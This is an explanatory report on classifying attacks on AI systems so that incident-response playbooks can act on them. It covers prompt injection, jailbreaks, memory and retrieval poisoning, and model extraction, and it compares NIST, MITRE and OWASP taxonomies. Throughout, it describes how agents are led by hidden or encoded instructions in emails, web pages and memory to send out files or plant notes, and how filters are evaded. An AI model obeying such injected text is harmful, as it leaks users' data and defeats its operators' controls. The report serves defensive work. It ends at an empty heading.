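# Classifying attacks on AI systems into types for automated incident response

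## What counts as an attack on an AI system, and what happens after one is detected?

Attack classification assigns a type, such as prompt injection or model extraction, to a detected attack on an AI system. The type helps a person or program choose a response, such as ending a conversation, deleting a stored note, revoking a credential, or restoring a set of documents. Classification draws on the older fields of adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks on systems that learn from data, and incident response, which aims to limit and repair the damage after a computer attack.

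*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines an attack as an intentional action by an adversary, so an assistant that simply misreads an invoice has not been attacked. Monitoring software has trouble distinguishing attacks from errors because it records behaviour and can only infer intent. Microsoft warns in its guidance on AI incidents that bad behaviour can result from a combination of training data, fine-tuning, retrieved material and user context, and that investigators may never isolate a single defect.

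An attack also need not succeed. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), collected the entries to two public prompt-injection competitions and found that only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective. Contestants try variants in bulk, so that figure is not a success rate for attacks on deployed systems, but it shows why "attack" and "incident" need separate definitions. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, adopt the definition in US law, under which an incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate law or security policy. Whether a failed attempt meets that definition depends on an organisation's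 criteria.

### The parts of a deployed system

Most systems relevant here are built around a large language model (LLM), a network that produces text in reply to text. Damianakis and Psounis write its input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩. The system prompt s holds the developer's standing instructions, u is the user's message, and d is a set of data segments: retrieved documents, web pages, tool results and memory contents. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as material to work on.

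LLM applications receive instructions and data as text in one input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many of these applications' weaknesses to this lack of separate channels. It compares the problem to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text that someone types into a web form runs as a database command.

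An attack can do more harm when the LLM is an agent, meaning that it acts through tools. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the agent plans, selects a tool, executes it, updates the stored state, and repeats until the task is done or the budget runs out. The result of each tool call goes back into the model's input, so text that enters at one step can influence the next.

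Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four capabilities an attacker may have: control of training data, the ability to send queries, control of resources the model will read, and control of the model itself. The rough breakdown below applies these capabilities to the parts of a system and adds insiders.

| Part | What it is | How an attacker reaches it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The trained network, including its safety training | By planting training samples, tampering with published weights, abusing fine-tuning, or just sending queries |
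| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions | An insider can rewrite it; an outsider can sometimes get the model to repeat it |
| User message | What the person types or pastes | Anyone with access to the service can write one |
| Retrieved documents | Emails, files and web pages that the software looks up and adds to the input | Anyone who can write or edit such a page, file or email |
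| Memory | Notes that the assistant keeps between sessions | Usually through the assistant, by getting it to write the note |
| Tools | Functions that send mail, run code or query databases | By steering the model's calls, publishing a malicious plug-in, or taking over a connected service |
| Logs | Records of prompts, outputs, tool calls and memory changes | Through privileged access, for instance to cover tracks |

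Of the adversaries behind this table, the one Dehghantanha calls the malicious content provider is the awkward one to defend against. This attacker plants the attack in a web page or PDF and doesn't need an account on the system, because the system fetches the attack when handling the victim's own request.

Vendors try to make up for the missing separation by ranking the sources of text. In Damianakis and Psounis's summary, the model trainer's hard rules rank highest, followed by the platform's prompt, the developer's prompt and the user's message. Tool outputs, retrieved documents, automatically extracted memories and even text that a user quotes in a message have no authority. This ranking condenses several vendors' documents and is not a standard. It describes how a model should behave, and attackers look for cases where the model behaves differently.

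### A running example: the email assistant

In a hypothetical case, an office worker asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's mail. One message, from an outsider, contains an instruction formatted like a system notice. The sender claims the matter is urgent and hides part of the instruction in an encoding, a reversible rewriting of text that a model can often read but a person can't read at a glance. The assistant follows the instruction. It sends a file from the worker's drive to an outside address and stores a note in its memory listing that address as a trusted contact, while the worker sees an ordinary summary.

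Published reports describe attacks like the one in the story. Vassilev and colleagues describe injections that make an email model forward messages to an attacker's inbox, and others that hide their commands in Base64, a common encoding. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* describes the Morris II worm, a proof of concept in which a malicious email entered an assistant's retrieval database and the assistant then wrote further emails containing the same prompt and sensitive information. Damianakis and Psounis also list EchoLeak, a vendor-confirmed exploit that extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything.

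### The main families of attack

*Prompt injection* is text from an attacker that a model treats as an instruction overriding those of the application or the user. It is direct when the attacker types it as the user, and indirect when it arrives in data, as in the email example. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, again ranked prompt injection first in its 2026 list for LLM applications. However, recorded incidents remain relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

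A *jailbreak* attacks a model's safety training to obtain content that the model learned to refuse. One well-known method is role-play, in which the attacker gives the model a persona whose habits conflict with the model's safety rules. Other jailbreaks put the request in a form that the model understands but its safety training did not cover, such as a cipher or a less common language.

*Evasion* means altering an input so that a model misclassifies it but a person would still recognize it. The standard example is a slightly altered stop sign that a vision system classifies as a speed-limit sign. In attacks on LLMs, the target is often the filter that screens messages, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list changes to script, Unicode characters, word boundaries and language as ways to get past it. Software that detects or classifies attacks is also vulnerable to evasion.

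*Training-data poisoning* happens before deployment. The attacker adds or modifies samples so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants, sometimes only when a trigger phrase appears. Vassilev and colleagues describe one cheap way to do this. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy domains on the list and replace their content.

*Retrieval poisoning* plants text in the collection that a system searches at run time, and *memory poisoning* plants it in an assistant's stored memory so that it affects later sessions. Neither changes the model's weights. One document may be enough, according to work on the Phantom attack that Vassilev and colleagues cite. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang object to using the word "poisoning" alone because it doesn't specify what the attacker has corrupted. A defender needs to know this to decide what to clean.

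*Model extraction* copies a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it many times. Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that an exact copy is impossible but that an attacker can reconstruct a different model with similar performance. They also report that researchers used only queries to recover the previously unknown internal dimensions of production LLMs and one layer of their weights. An attacker who learns a model's weights can use them to mount stronger attacks.

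*Resource exhaustion* wastes computing time or money through endless loops, very long outputs or excessive retrieval. OWASP's 2026 category for this is "unbounded consumption", according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Dehghantanha calls attacks that run up the victim's bill "Denial of Cash".

One attack can belong to several of these families. For example, a short instruction hidden in a web page can make a model run a slow background task. This attack is an indirect injection by its route and resource exhaustion by its effect. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang deliberately avoid treating attack names as mutually exclusive, and give the example of an injection that arrives in a poisoned document, is disguised with Unicode tricks, leaks a prompt and then calls a tool that has too many privileges. The email case also combines several types, with indirect injection,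 an encoding that may get the message past a filter, and memory poisoning.

### Why injection and jailbreak overlap without coinciding

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are defined differently, although they share methods and people use the terms almost interchangeably. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal, which is to get content the model would refuse to give, and its target, which is the model's safety training. They define an injection by how it works: attacker text overrides the instructions of an application or a user. An attack with no such instructions to override is therefore not an injection, however it is worded.

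An attack can be a prompt injection, a jailbreak, or both. Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor, or making a translation tool write code, is only an injection because it breaks the application's rules without involving the model's safety training. Sending the "grandma" exploit, a role-play trick, to a model with no system prompt is only a jailbreak. A user who talks the support bot out of its instructions and into producing content it should refuse has done both.

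Researchers disagree about where prompt injection ends and jailbreaking begins. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang allow that jailbreaking can be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, one by the system's main user, but also list jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect injection. The definition of Damianakis and Psounis seems more useful for reading logs, because an analyst can check separately whether the text overrode a trusted instruction and whether it was meant to elicit refused content. For the email assistant, the first answer is yes and the second is no, because it sent a file to the wrong person but sending files is one of its normal tasks.

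### The response cycle

NIST's 2012 incident-handling guide divided the work into a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. In the 2025 revision, Nelson and colleagues replaced the cycle with six broader functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover). Their reason is that incidents were relatively rare in 2012 and usually over within a day or two, whereas they now occur frequently and recovery often takes weeks or months. They also map the old phases onto the new functions and tell organisations to use whichever model suits them.

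Guidance on responding to incidents in AI systems still uses the old phases. *Defending AI Systems*, from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), organises its advice around them. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, also uses them in a talk abstract published by NIST (2026), but adds that each phase needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an autonomous agent.

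In the email case, the steps would run roughly as follows. *Preparation* comes first and determines what can be found out later. CoSAI recommends capturing prompts, model activity, tool executions and changes to memory, and a company that didn't capture memory changes would have no record of the planted note. *Detection and analysis* begins when monitoring flags the outgoing file. *Containment* keeps the incident from spreading, for instance by suspending the assistant's permission to send mail. *Eradication* removes what the attacker left behind and closes the way in, which here means deleting the note and putting the message out of the assistant's reach. *Recovery* returns the assistant to normal service, after a check that any restored copy of its memory is clean. In the *review*, the company looks for the causes and uses the lessons to improve its preparation. Nelson and colleagues advise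 sharing lessons as soon as they emerge. These steps can't undo the file's disclosure, so the company may also have to notify people.

Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automating some containment and eradication, provided that human handlers can still choose actions manually. AI strengthens the case for automation because the system under attack produces output at machine speed. Microsoft says that a gap in a safety classifier yields thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees the first. However, Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that existing frameworks do not adequately cover systems whose reasons for acting nobody can observe, and that responders who cannot tell how far the damage reaches may shut down far more than they need to. Both arguments rest on experience and principle, not measurements, but together they explain the interest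 in a fast, narrow response.

### Detection, classification and how to score them

Nelson and colleagues treat detecting an attack and identifying its type as separate steps. An organisation first declares an incident when events meet its criteria. It then validates the report before sorting the incident by type in a more detailed review. The type may guide the choice of containment, often through a playbook, a written sequence of response steps.

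The sample types are data breach, ransomware, account takeover and denial of service. An analyst could correctly file the email case under "data breach", but the label would not show that a note is still in the assistant's memory.

Detection and classification also fail in different ways. If the detector misses an attack, the classifier never receives it. If the detector flags a harmless message, a classifier limited to attack types will assign it one of them. Some software merges the two steps by adding "benign" to the list of types, which is convenient but makes it easy to mistake a good score at detecting attacks for a good score at telling them apart.

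Precision and recall are the usual measures of a classifier. Precision is the share of the labels it assigned that are correct, and recall is the share of the true labels that it assigned. Suppose analysts give seven attacks ten labels in all, because some attacks have more than one type, and a classifier then labels the same seven attacks.

| Type | True labels | Labels assigned | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
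| Prompt injection | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Memory poisoning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All types | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and recall is 6/10, or 0.60. Micro-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two after pooling the label decisions for all records, as in the bottom row: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), which comes to about 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the weaker figure when the two lie far apart. A classifier with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 scores 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.55. (If every attack has exactly one true type and receives exactly one label, each mistake counts once as a wrong label and once as a missed one, so precision, recall and micro-F1 all equal plain accuracy.)

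Pooling can hide a classifier's failure to detect an entire type of attack. The classifier in the table scores 0.67 even though it never finds memory poisoning. Another classifier that caught the memory poisoning but missed one more injection would get the same score, but its detection would have sent someone to look for the note in the email assistant's memory.

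## Why does automated response need the type of an attack?

Automated response needs the type of an attack because an action that stops one type may do nothing about another. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) describes two cases that show this. Tay, a chatbot Microsoft ran on Twitter in 2016, learned from the messages people sent it, and within hours trolls had taught it to post racist tweets. Microsoft shut it down within a day. Blocking the trolls' accounts would not have undone what the bot had learned. MathGPT answered maths problems by having a language model write Python code, which the system then ran. Researchers found a prompt that made it print the server's secret settings, including an API key, the password that one program uses to log in to another. The attack did not damage the model, but a leaked key keeps working until someone cancels it, even if the system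 that leaked it is shut down.

Security teams keep separate playbooks for older kinds of attack. *When the Playbook Breaks*, by Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, says that most security organisations have mature playbooks for ransomware, email fraud and cloud account takeover, but very few have a documented response to a successful prompt injection against a working assistant. The writers are consultants at Deloitte Italy, so they have some commercial interest in the gap. CoSAI (2025) makes a similar point in announcing its own playbooks, and lists some choices a responder may face: going back to an earlier version of the model, purging the memory, or rebuilding the document index.

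### Different types, different first actions

CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) contains six sample playbooks that cover five types of attack, because two deal with planted memories.

The prompt-injection playbook starts with a scan for known attack templates in the user's messages, the retrieved documents and the agent's configuration. The next step depends on where the scan finds one. If a user typed it, the software suspends the session and a person reviews the prompts. If it came from a retrieved document, the software removes the document or applies stricter filtering and ranking. If it is in the agent's configuration, the software takes the agent offline. The software therefore needs to know the delivery route, as well as the label "prompt injection", to choose a first action. In the email case, suspending the session would lock out the office worker, who did nothing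 wrong, and leave the message in the mailbox for the assistant to read again.

One of the memory playbooks responds to MINJA ("memory injection attack"). In this attack, a user with no access to the memory store asks the agent innocent-looking questions that lead it to save malicious reasoning in its own records. When someone later asks about a particular patient or product, the agent retrieves those records as examples to follow. The attacker's session may be over by then, so ending sessions doesn't help, and the software has to cut off the affected part of the memory. The other memory playbook responds to AgentPoison, an attack that plants records the agent will retrieve when a query contains a trigger. That playbook's first action is to isolate suspicious records in the agent's memory or document store.

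CoSAI's example of retrieval poisoning is Poison-RAG, an attack on recommender systems in which the attacker changes only an item's tags, for instance to push a rival's product down the ranking. In response, the software removes the item from the search index, a person corrects the tags, and the software rebuilds the index.

The credential playbook covers server-side request forgery, which tricks a server into sending a request for the attacker. In 2019 an attacker used it to obtain temporary cloud credentials from the bank Capital One and copied the personal data of over 106 million people. That was a conventional cloud breach, but AI systems often run on the same infrastructure. The playbook's first action is to isolate the machine and revoke its credentials. Responders then audit the access logs and notify regulators and customers.

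The playbook for training-data poisoning covers only detection. Software scans the dataset for odd labels or shifts in distribution, and a person reviews the results. The playbook has no containment step, although CoSAI promised one in every playbook in its announcement. Elsewhere in the framework, CoSAI recommends removing the poisoned data and reverting to a secure version of the model.

The first actions in the table come from these playbooks. The last column is inferred from what the wrong action would leave untouched or damage.

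| Attack type | First action | Harm if the wrong playbook runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training-data poisoning | Scan the dataset and have a person confirm the result | Purging memory or documents leaves the model with its hidden behaviour |
| Direct prompt injection | Suspend the user's session | Filtering documents leaves the attacker free to keep typing |
| Indirect prompt injection | Filter or remove the document | Suspending the session locks out the victim, and the document reaches the next user |
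| Injection in an agent's configuration | Take the agent offline | Ending one session doesn't help, because the next starts with the same instructions |
| Memory poisoning | Block access to the affected memory | Ending the session leaves the planted note to work in later ones |
| Retrieval poisoning | Take the item out of the index | Purging memory deletes the user's own notes, and searches still return the item |
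| Cloud credential abuse | Isolate the machine and revoke its credentials | The attacker goes on copying data while responders examine prompts |

### Playbooks that software can run

CoSAI wrote its playbooks in CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations), a format meant to let organisations share playbooks and run them on different security products. The standards body OASIS published the current specification, *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, in November 2023. A CACAO playbook is a structured text file that opens with metadata, such as the name, author and severity, followed by a workflow. It can also define the people or programs that carry out the commands and the systems they act on, and it can include a digital signature so that recipients can check that nobody has altered the file.

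A workflow needs at least a start, an end, and one step between them that either performs an action or calls another playbook. It can also include steps that run in parallel, repeat, or branch on a condition. The attack type can therefore determine which playbook starts or which path the workflow takes at a branching step inside a general playbook.

An action step lists its commands in order and can name one step to run next on success and another on failure. A command can be written for a machine, such as a request to a firewall to block an address, or be a plain instruction to a person. So a single playbook can suspend a session automatically and then wait for an analyst to approve deleting a memory.

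Two parts of the specification help in deciding how much software should do by itself. OASIS separates mitigation, which limits the damage while a proper fix isn't possible, from remediation, which returns the system to normal. Responders usually reverse a mitigation afterwards, so running the wrong one may only waste some time. The specification also has an optional impact score from 0 to 100, in which the playbook's author estimates how much running it could disrupt the organisation, however serious the incident is. OASIS suggests that a purely investigative playbook might score 1, and that one that changes firewall rules or quarantines laptops would score higher. Software could run low-impact playbooks even when the attack's label is doubtful and leave the others to a person, but the scores may not be comparable. The training-data playbook has an impact score of 60, even though it only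 scans a dataset and asks someone to look at the results.

The sample playbooks would also need repairs before they could run. Five of the six use a "decision" step, which isn't a step type in CACAO 2.0, and omit the required field for the specification version. A program that enforces the standard would reject them until someone rewrote those steps as conditions and added the missing field. OASIS expects most shared playbooks to need changes to fit the organisation that receives them, although CoSAI calls its own "immediately usable".

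### A memory-poisoning playbook from trigger to recovery

In the email case, the memory playbook would start with a monitor that examines each new record in the assistant's memory. It looks for duplicates, for shifts in meaning, and for "bridging" patterns, which are reasoning steps that connect a harmless question to a malicious conclusion. Suppose it flags the note that lists an outside address as a trusted contact. (If it flagged nothing, the playbook would end here.)

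The software then suspends access to that part of the memory and isolates the current session, so the assistant can no longer look up the false contact. It sends the security team a snapshot of the memory, the logs, and the messages that may have planted the note. Analysts compare the note with earlier, harmless records to confirm that an attacker planted it. They delete or relabel it, and if it has affected how the assistant plans its tasks, they also reset or retrain the assistant. The last step is to record the incident for later audits.

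The playbook has no step for checking that the repair worked. A team would have to rely on the framework's general advice, in which CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the attack, restoring service in phases, and monitoring more closely for a while.

A more serious gap is that nothing in this playbook removes the email, so the assistant could read it again the next morning and write the same note to memory. The injection playbook has a step for filtering the message but no step for checking the memory. Either playbook alone would leave part of the attack in place unless an analyst noticed it. CACAO has a step for calling one playbook from another, which could join the two, but none of the samples uses it.

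### Guidance from OWASP and Microsoft

OWASP's guide separates types less, giving a single list of containment measures for six kinds of attack on AI systems (prompt injection, evasion, model poisoning, data exfiltration, retrieval poisoning and agent exploitation). The list includes quarantining suspicious sessions, isolating system prompts that may have leaked, and throttling accounts that send unusual numbers of queries. Supply-chain attacks have their own list, with steps that depend on where the model came from. OWASP advises a company that built the model to disconnect the server that runs it, and a company that rents the model from a supplier to cut the connection and replace the associated passwords and keys.

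Several entries in the shared list are useful against only some of the six attacks. It recommends throttling queries to prevent model extraction, and the matching list for eradication recommends cleaning the training data "if poisoning is suspected". A responder who doesn't know the type may waste time on steps that don't apply. The lists also have gaps. No entry for containment, eradication or recovery covers removing a planted document from a knowledge base, even though retrieval poisoning is one of the six attacks. OWASP itself recommends that organisations write detailed runbooks for specific types of AI incident and connect them to their security software.

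The OWASP guide's example targets for a critical incident are less than 15 minutes for initial containment, 4 hours for eradication and 8 hours to get the service running again. An analyst reading the logs and classifying the attack by hand could easily use up the first 15 minutes, which is a practical reason to have software assign the type.

Microsoft (2026) published a playbook in March for what it calls prompt abuse. It describes three forms: attempts to override a system's instructions, attempts to extract sensitive information the user shouldn't see, and instructions hidden in content. The playbook has five steps and recommends Microsoft products for each: find out which AI tools people are using, monitor the prompts, restrict access, investigate and respond, and keep checking afterwards.

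The worked example is an indirect injection. A finance analyst asks an AI tool to summarise a news article from an emailed link. The link has an instruction after the # sign, in a part of the address that browsers don't send to the website. The tool copies the whole link into its prompt, and the model follows the instruction and writes a slanted summary. In the response step, the security team matches the tool's activity with the links and files involved, and can then block access or change permissions.

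The type matters here too. A responder who knows that this is an indirect injection can look for the text that carried it and have the tool strip that part of every link, which is one of Microsoft's mitigations. If the responder knows only that "prompt abuse" took place, they might suspend the analyst, whose account sent the prompt. Neither response corrects the summary, so the analyst should also be told that it's unreliable.

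All this is expert advice, and it doesn't show how much knowing the attack type improves a response. CoSAI's case studies don't show this either, since they mostly describe how the attacks work.

### What knowing the type is worth

A calculation with invented figures can at least show what the answer depends on. Suppose one attack in ten poisons memory. Ending a session does 1 unit of harm. Ending it and restoring the memory from a clean copy does 10, because users lose recent notes and someone has to check the copy. Leaving poisoned memory in place adds another 50.

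A team that can detect attacks but can't tell their types has to respond to them all in the same way. If it only ends sessions, the expected loss per attack is 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 6. If it always restores the memory as well, the loss is 10. A team that knows the type can restore the memory only when needed, which reduces the expected loss to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. This is 4.1 less per attack than only ending sessions, the better of the two uniform responses.

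More generally, let *e* be the cost of ending a session, *r* the cost of ending it and restoring memory, *h* the further harm from poisoned memory left in place, and *p* the share of attacks that poison memory. As long as *r* lies between *e* and *e* + *h*, the value of knowing the type is

min( *p*(*e* + *h* − *r*), (1 − *p*)(*r* − *e*) ).

The first term is the saving compared with only ending sessions (4.1 with the figures above), and the second is the saving compared with always restoring memory (8.1). The smaller saving is the relevant one, because a team that couldn't tell the types apart would choose the better of these two blanket policies.

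The value of knowing an attack's type depends heavily on the mix of attacks. If only one attack in a hundred poisoned memory, the value would be just 0.41, since ending the session would nearly always be right. The value peaks at 7.38, when 18% of attacks poison memory, because the two blanket policies then do equally well and a team that doesn't know the type has no good default.

These calculations assume the label is always correct. A classifier that missed half of the memory poisonings but made no other mistakes would raise the cost from 1.9 to 3.95. That is still less than 6, so even a fairly poor classifier could be worth using here. How sure software should be before it acts on a label is a separate problem.

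### When a plain alarm is enough

Classifying attacks may be unnecessary if one low-cost action suits every type. Suppose ending a session and restoring the memory together cost 2 instead of 10, with the other figures unchanged.

| Policy | Cost if restoring costs 10 | Cost if restoring costs 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only end the session | 6 | 6 |
| Always restore memory too | 10 | 2 |
| Match the response to the type | 1.9 | 1.1 |

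Knowing the type is now worth only 0.9 per attack. If the work of building, running and correcting a classifier outweighs that benefit, the team should skip it and restore the memory after every alarm. An assistant that kept every version of its notes might come close to this situation, because software could undo recent changes in seconds. But someone has to know how far back to go. MINJA's records can sit in memory long before a question triggers them, so undoing only the last day's changes would miss a record planted last month.

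A system's design can also narrow the choice of response, as a label for the attack would. CoSAI sorts short-term containment measures by architecture: content filters for a plain LLM, a memory reset for one with memory, a quarantine of the data source for one that retrieves documents, and disabled tools for an agent. A chatbot without memory, documents or tools can't suffer most of the attacks in the first table, so its operators may need only an alarm that doesn't specify the type of attack. The email assistant has all three. CoSAI recommends combining the strategies for agents that also retrieve documents, but a team that applied every measure after every alarm would repeatedly shut down most of the product.

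Another alternative is to limit what the model can do. Microsoft (2025) lists user consent and the "deterministic" blocking of known ways to steal data among its defences against indirect injection, where "deterministic" means that ordinary code enforces the rule whatever the model outputs. OWASP describes how researchers used a web page with hidden instructions to make ChatGPT Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, send a user's private data to an outside site. OpenAI and others responded by vetting web content and asking users to confirm actions. If the email assistant had needed permission to send any file outside the company, the worker could have stopped the theft without anyone classifying the attack.

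Strong enough limits on actions could make the label worthless. Suppose they cut the harm from poisoned memory in the original figures from 50 to 5. The loss from only ending sessions would then be 1.5 per attack, and restoring memory, at a loss of 10, would never be worthwhile, even if the team knew that an attack had poisoned it. But such limits protect only against harm done through actions. In Microsoft's example of the slanted news summary, the tool sends no emails and runs no code, so there would be nothing to block.

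## What do existing taxonomies sort attacks by?

CoSAI names its playbooks after different kinds of things. "Memory poisoning" refers to the part of the system that an attacker corrupted, whereas "prompt injection" refers to how the attack works. Both names fit the email case.

Published taxonomies differ in the property they sort attacks by, which this report calls the axis. A label helps a responder if its axis is relevant to the decision they have to make. Seven axes are relevant to incident response, and most taxonomies mix several of them.

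### Seven axes

The *attacker's goal* is what the attacker wants to achieve. Vassilev and colleagues use four goals in the NIST taxonomy: making a system unavailable, violating its integrity (so that it produces the results the attacker wants instead of the correct ones), compromising privacy, and enabling misuse. Software can only infer the goal, but Damianakis and Psounis make this easier by treating the goal as the category of the request in the attack text. A message that asks the assistant to send a file outside the company therefore counts as attempted data theft, regardless of what its author intended. The planted note is harder to sort this way because it lists a contact but contains no request.

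*Access* is what the attacker has to control to carry out the attack. In the email case, the outsider needed only the worker's address. The four attacker capabilities in the NIST taxonomy, such as control of training data, sort attacks by access. So do the older terms white-box, grey-box and black-box, which describe how much of the model an attacker can inspect.

The *delivery route* is how the attack text reaches the model. The broadest distinction is between direct and indirect injection, but Damianakis and Psounis also include the channel, the medium, and layout tricks that hide text from people but not from the model. The route can matter more than the wording. In August 2025, the browser company Brave disclosed an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser that gave the browsing agent a plainly worded instruction, hidden behind a spoiler tag on Reddit where a person wouldn't see it without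 clicking.

*Construction* is how the attacker builds the text, apart from what it requests and how it arrives. In the email case, it includes the imitation of a system notice, the claim of urgency and the encoding. The attacker could change all of these and still ask for the same file by the same route. Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy, PIAtlas, sorts attacks by construction alone, into six classes.

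The *stage* of an attack can mean two things. Vassilev and colleagues separate attacks during a model's training from attacks on a model in use. Other schemes follow the steps of the attack itself, which security specialists call a kill chain. One published scheme divides prompt injection into seven steps. In the email case, stealing the file may be the last step of one attack, and planting the note an early step of the next.

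The *component hit* is the part of the system that the attack changes or misuses, such as the model, the memory, the document index or a tool. It can differ from the route, as when the email arrived through the mailbox but corrupted the memory. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's complaint about the word "poisoning" concerns this axis.

The *consequence* is what happened. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) base their categories of consequence on STRIDE, an older checklist of six software threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They drop spoofing and repudiation, which in their view don't apply to attacks on a running model, and adapt the other four into safety bypass, hijacking of the system or its tools, information exfiltration, and service disruption. They call these "targets", which blurs the difference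 between a consequence and a goal. This matters little when sorting research papers, because people mostly publish attacks that work. In monitored traffic, many attempts may fail, as nearly all the competition entries did, and a failed attempt has a goal but no consequence.

### How NIST, MITRE and OWASP sort attacks

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI by goal and access, but the categories within that scheme lie on several axes. The table groups most of the categories that Damianakis and Psounis extracted from the 2025 edition.

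| Axis | Categories in the NIST taxonomy |
| --- | --- |
| Goal | Availability breakdown, integrity violation, privacy compromise, misuse enablement; more narrowly, jailbreaking, prompt extraction, training data extraction, model extraction, membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data), increased computation |
| Access | Training data control, query access, resource control, model control; white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks |
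| Delivery route | Direct prompting attacks, indirect prompt injection, knowledge base poisoning |
| Construction | Prefix injection, refusal suppression, style injection, role-play, special encoding, transformations of characters, words or whole prompts |
| Stage | Training-time and inference-time attacks; data, backdoor, targeted and model poisoning; supply chain attacks |
| Component hit | No separate set, though "data poisoning" and "model poisoning" name what the attacker corrupts |
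| Consequence | No set apart from the goals |

By a rough count, 13 of the 50 or so categories concern how an attack is constructed. An attack can fall into several categories, and the email case would need at least four: indirect prompt injection, resource control, privacy compromise, and "injection hiding" for the encoding. A responder couldn't tell from these labels that the assistant has a false note in its memory. The closest category is knowledge base poisoning, but a responder who saw that label would probably check the document collection instead.

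MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), which sorts attacks mainly by stage. The current release, from August 2026, has two levels, tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it. An attack with several steps therefore gets several labels.

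MITRE also publishes case studies that show why the steps are worth recording. One covers an attack on the software agent OpenClaw that the security company HiddenLayer disclosed in February 2026. A web page imitated the agent's control markers and got it to run a script that planted lasting instructions. A responder who knew only about the web page might block it and leave those instructions in place.

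Damianakis and Psounis find that ATLAS mixes stage with delivery, goal, component and how the attacker found the attack text. Unlike the NIST taxonomy and OWASP's entry on prompt injection, ATLAS has a category for text that imitates the system's own format. Only 8 of the 29 schemes in Damianakis and Psounis's main comparison have one.

The third version of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications, published on 4 August 2026, ranks risks of different kinds. For example, prompt injection is a way of attacking, while unbounded consumption is a consequence. Within the prompt injection entry, OWASP sorts attacks by how they are delivered, how they spread and how they are encoded. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the entry has no category for persuasion or role-play.

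OWASP's separate list for agentic applications, from December 2025, also has ten categories. Damianakis and Psounis left it out of their comparison because it classifies the risks of an application rather than the text of an attack. That could be an advantage for a responder, whose job is to protect the application. However, OWASP maps prompt injection to six of the ten categories, so identifying an attack as an injection narrows down the agentic risk only a little. A responder who knows the agentic risk may also still be unable to tell whether an injection caused it.

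### Forty-four schemes compared

Damianakis and Psounis searched for every taxonomy, standard and set of labels for prompt injection and jailbreaks published between 2022 and September 2026, and extracted 1,488 categories from 44 of them. They found that 779 of these categories at least partly describe how an attack is constructed, and the other 709 describe only other properties.

The nearly even split doesn't describe a typical scheme. About a quarter of NIST's categories concern construction, but all nine categories from Gandalf, a game in which players try to get a password out of a model, do. Schemes with more categories also have more influence on the split. Because the search was for schemes about prompt injection and jailbreaks, it would have found few that specialise in attacks such as training-data poisoning. Damianakis and Psounis did the sorting themselves, to test whether their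 own taxonomy could cover everyone else's categories.

Most schemes allow for attacks that combine techniques. Of the 29 in the main comparison, only four give each attack a single category, including the labelling scheme of LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant. Ten schemes, including those of NIST and MITRE, let an attack belong to several categories. Seven assign one category for each of several facets or stages, as OWASP does for prompt injection, and the remaining eight treat categories as parts that an attacker can combine. A response system that allows only one type per incident would have to discard much of what these schemes can record.

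The choice of scheme also changes how common an attack appears to be. Damianakis and Psounis describe 13 prompt-injection incidents that became public between 2024 and 2026. They treat text hidden only by layout as a matter of delivery, so they count obfuscation in one incident, or two if they include a documented variant. NIST's "injection hiding" covers both encoded and hidden text. Judging by their descriptions, eight of the 13 incidents would fit NIST's category in at least one version. Both counts are correct, but someone who saw only the smaller one might decide that hidden text was too rare to check for.

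OWASP ranks prompt injection first in its top ten, though it says injection would not make the list on raw incident numbers alone. Injections may cause few recorded incidents, but the numbers could also be low partly because people file incidents by consequence. If an injected email leads to the loss of a file, an analyst may record the incident as a "data breach", and the injection then won't appear in the totals. Counting by OWASP's agentic categories could also make injection look rarer than it is, because it would be spread over six rows.

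### How far benchmarks cover the known attacks

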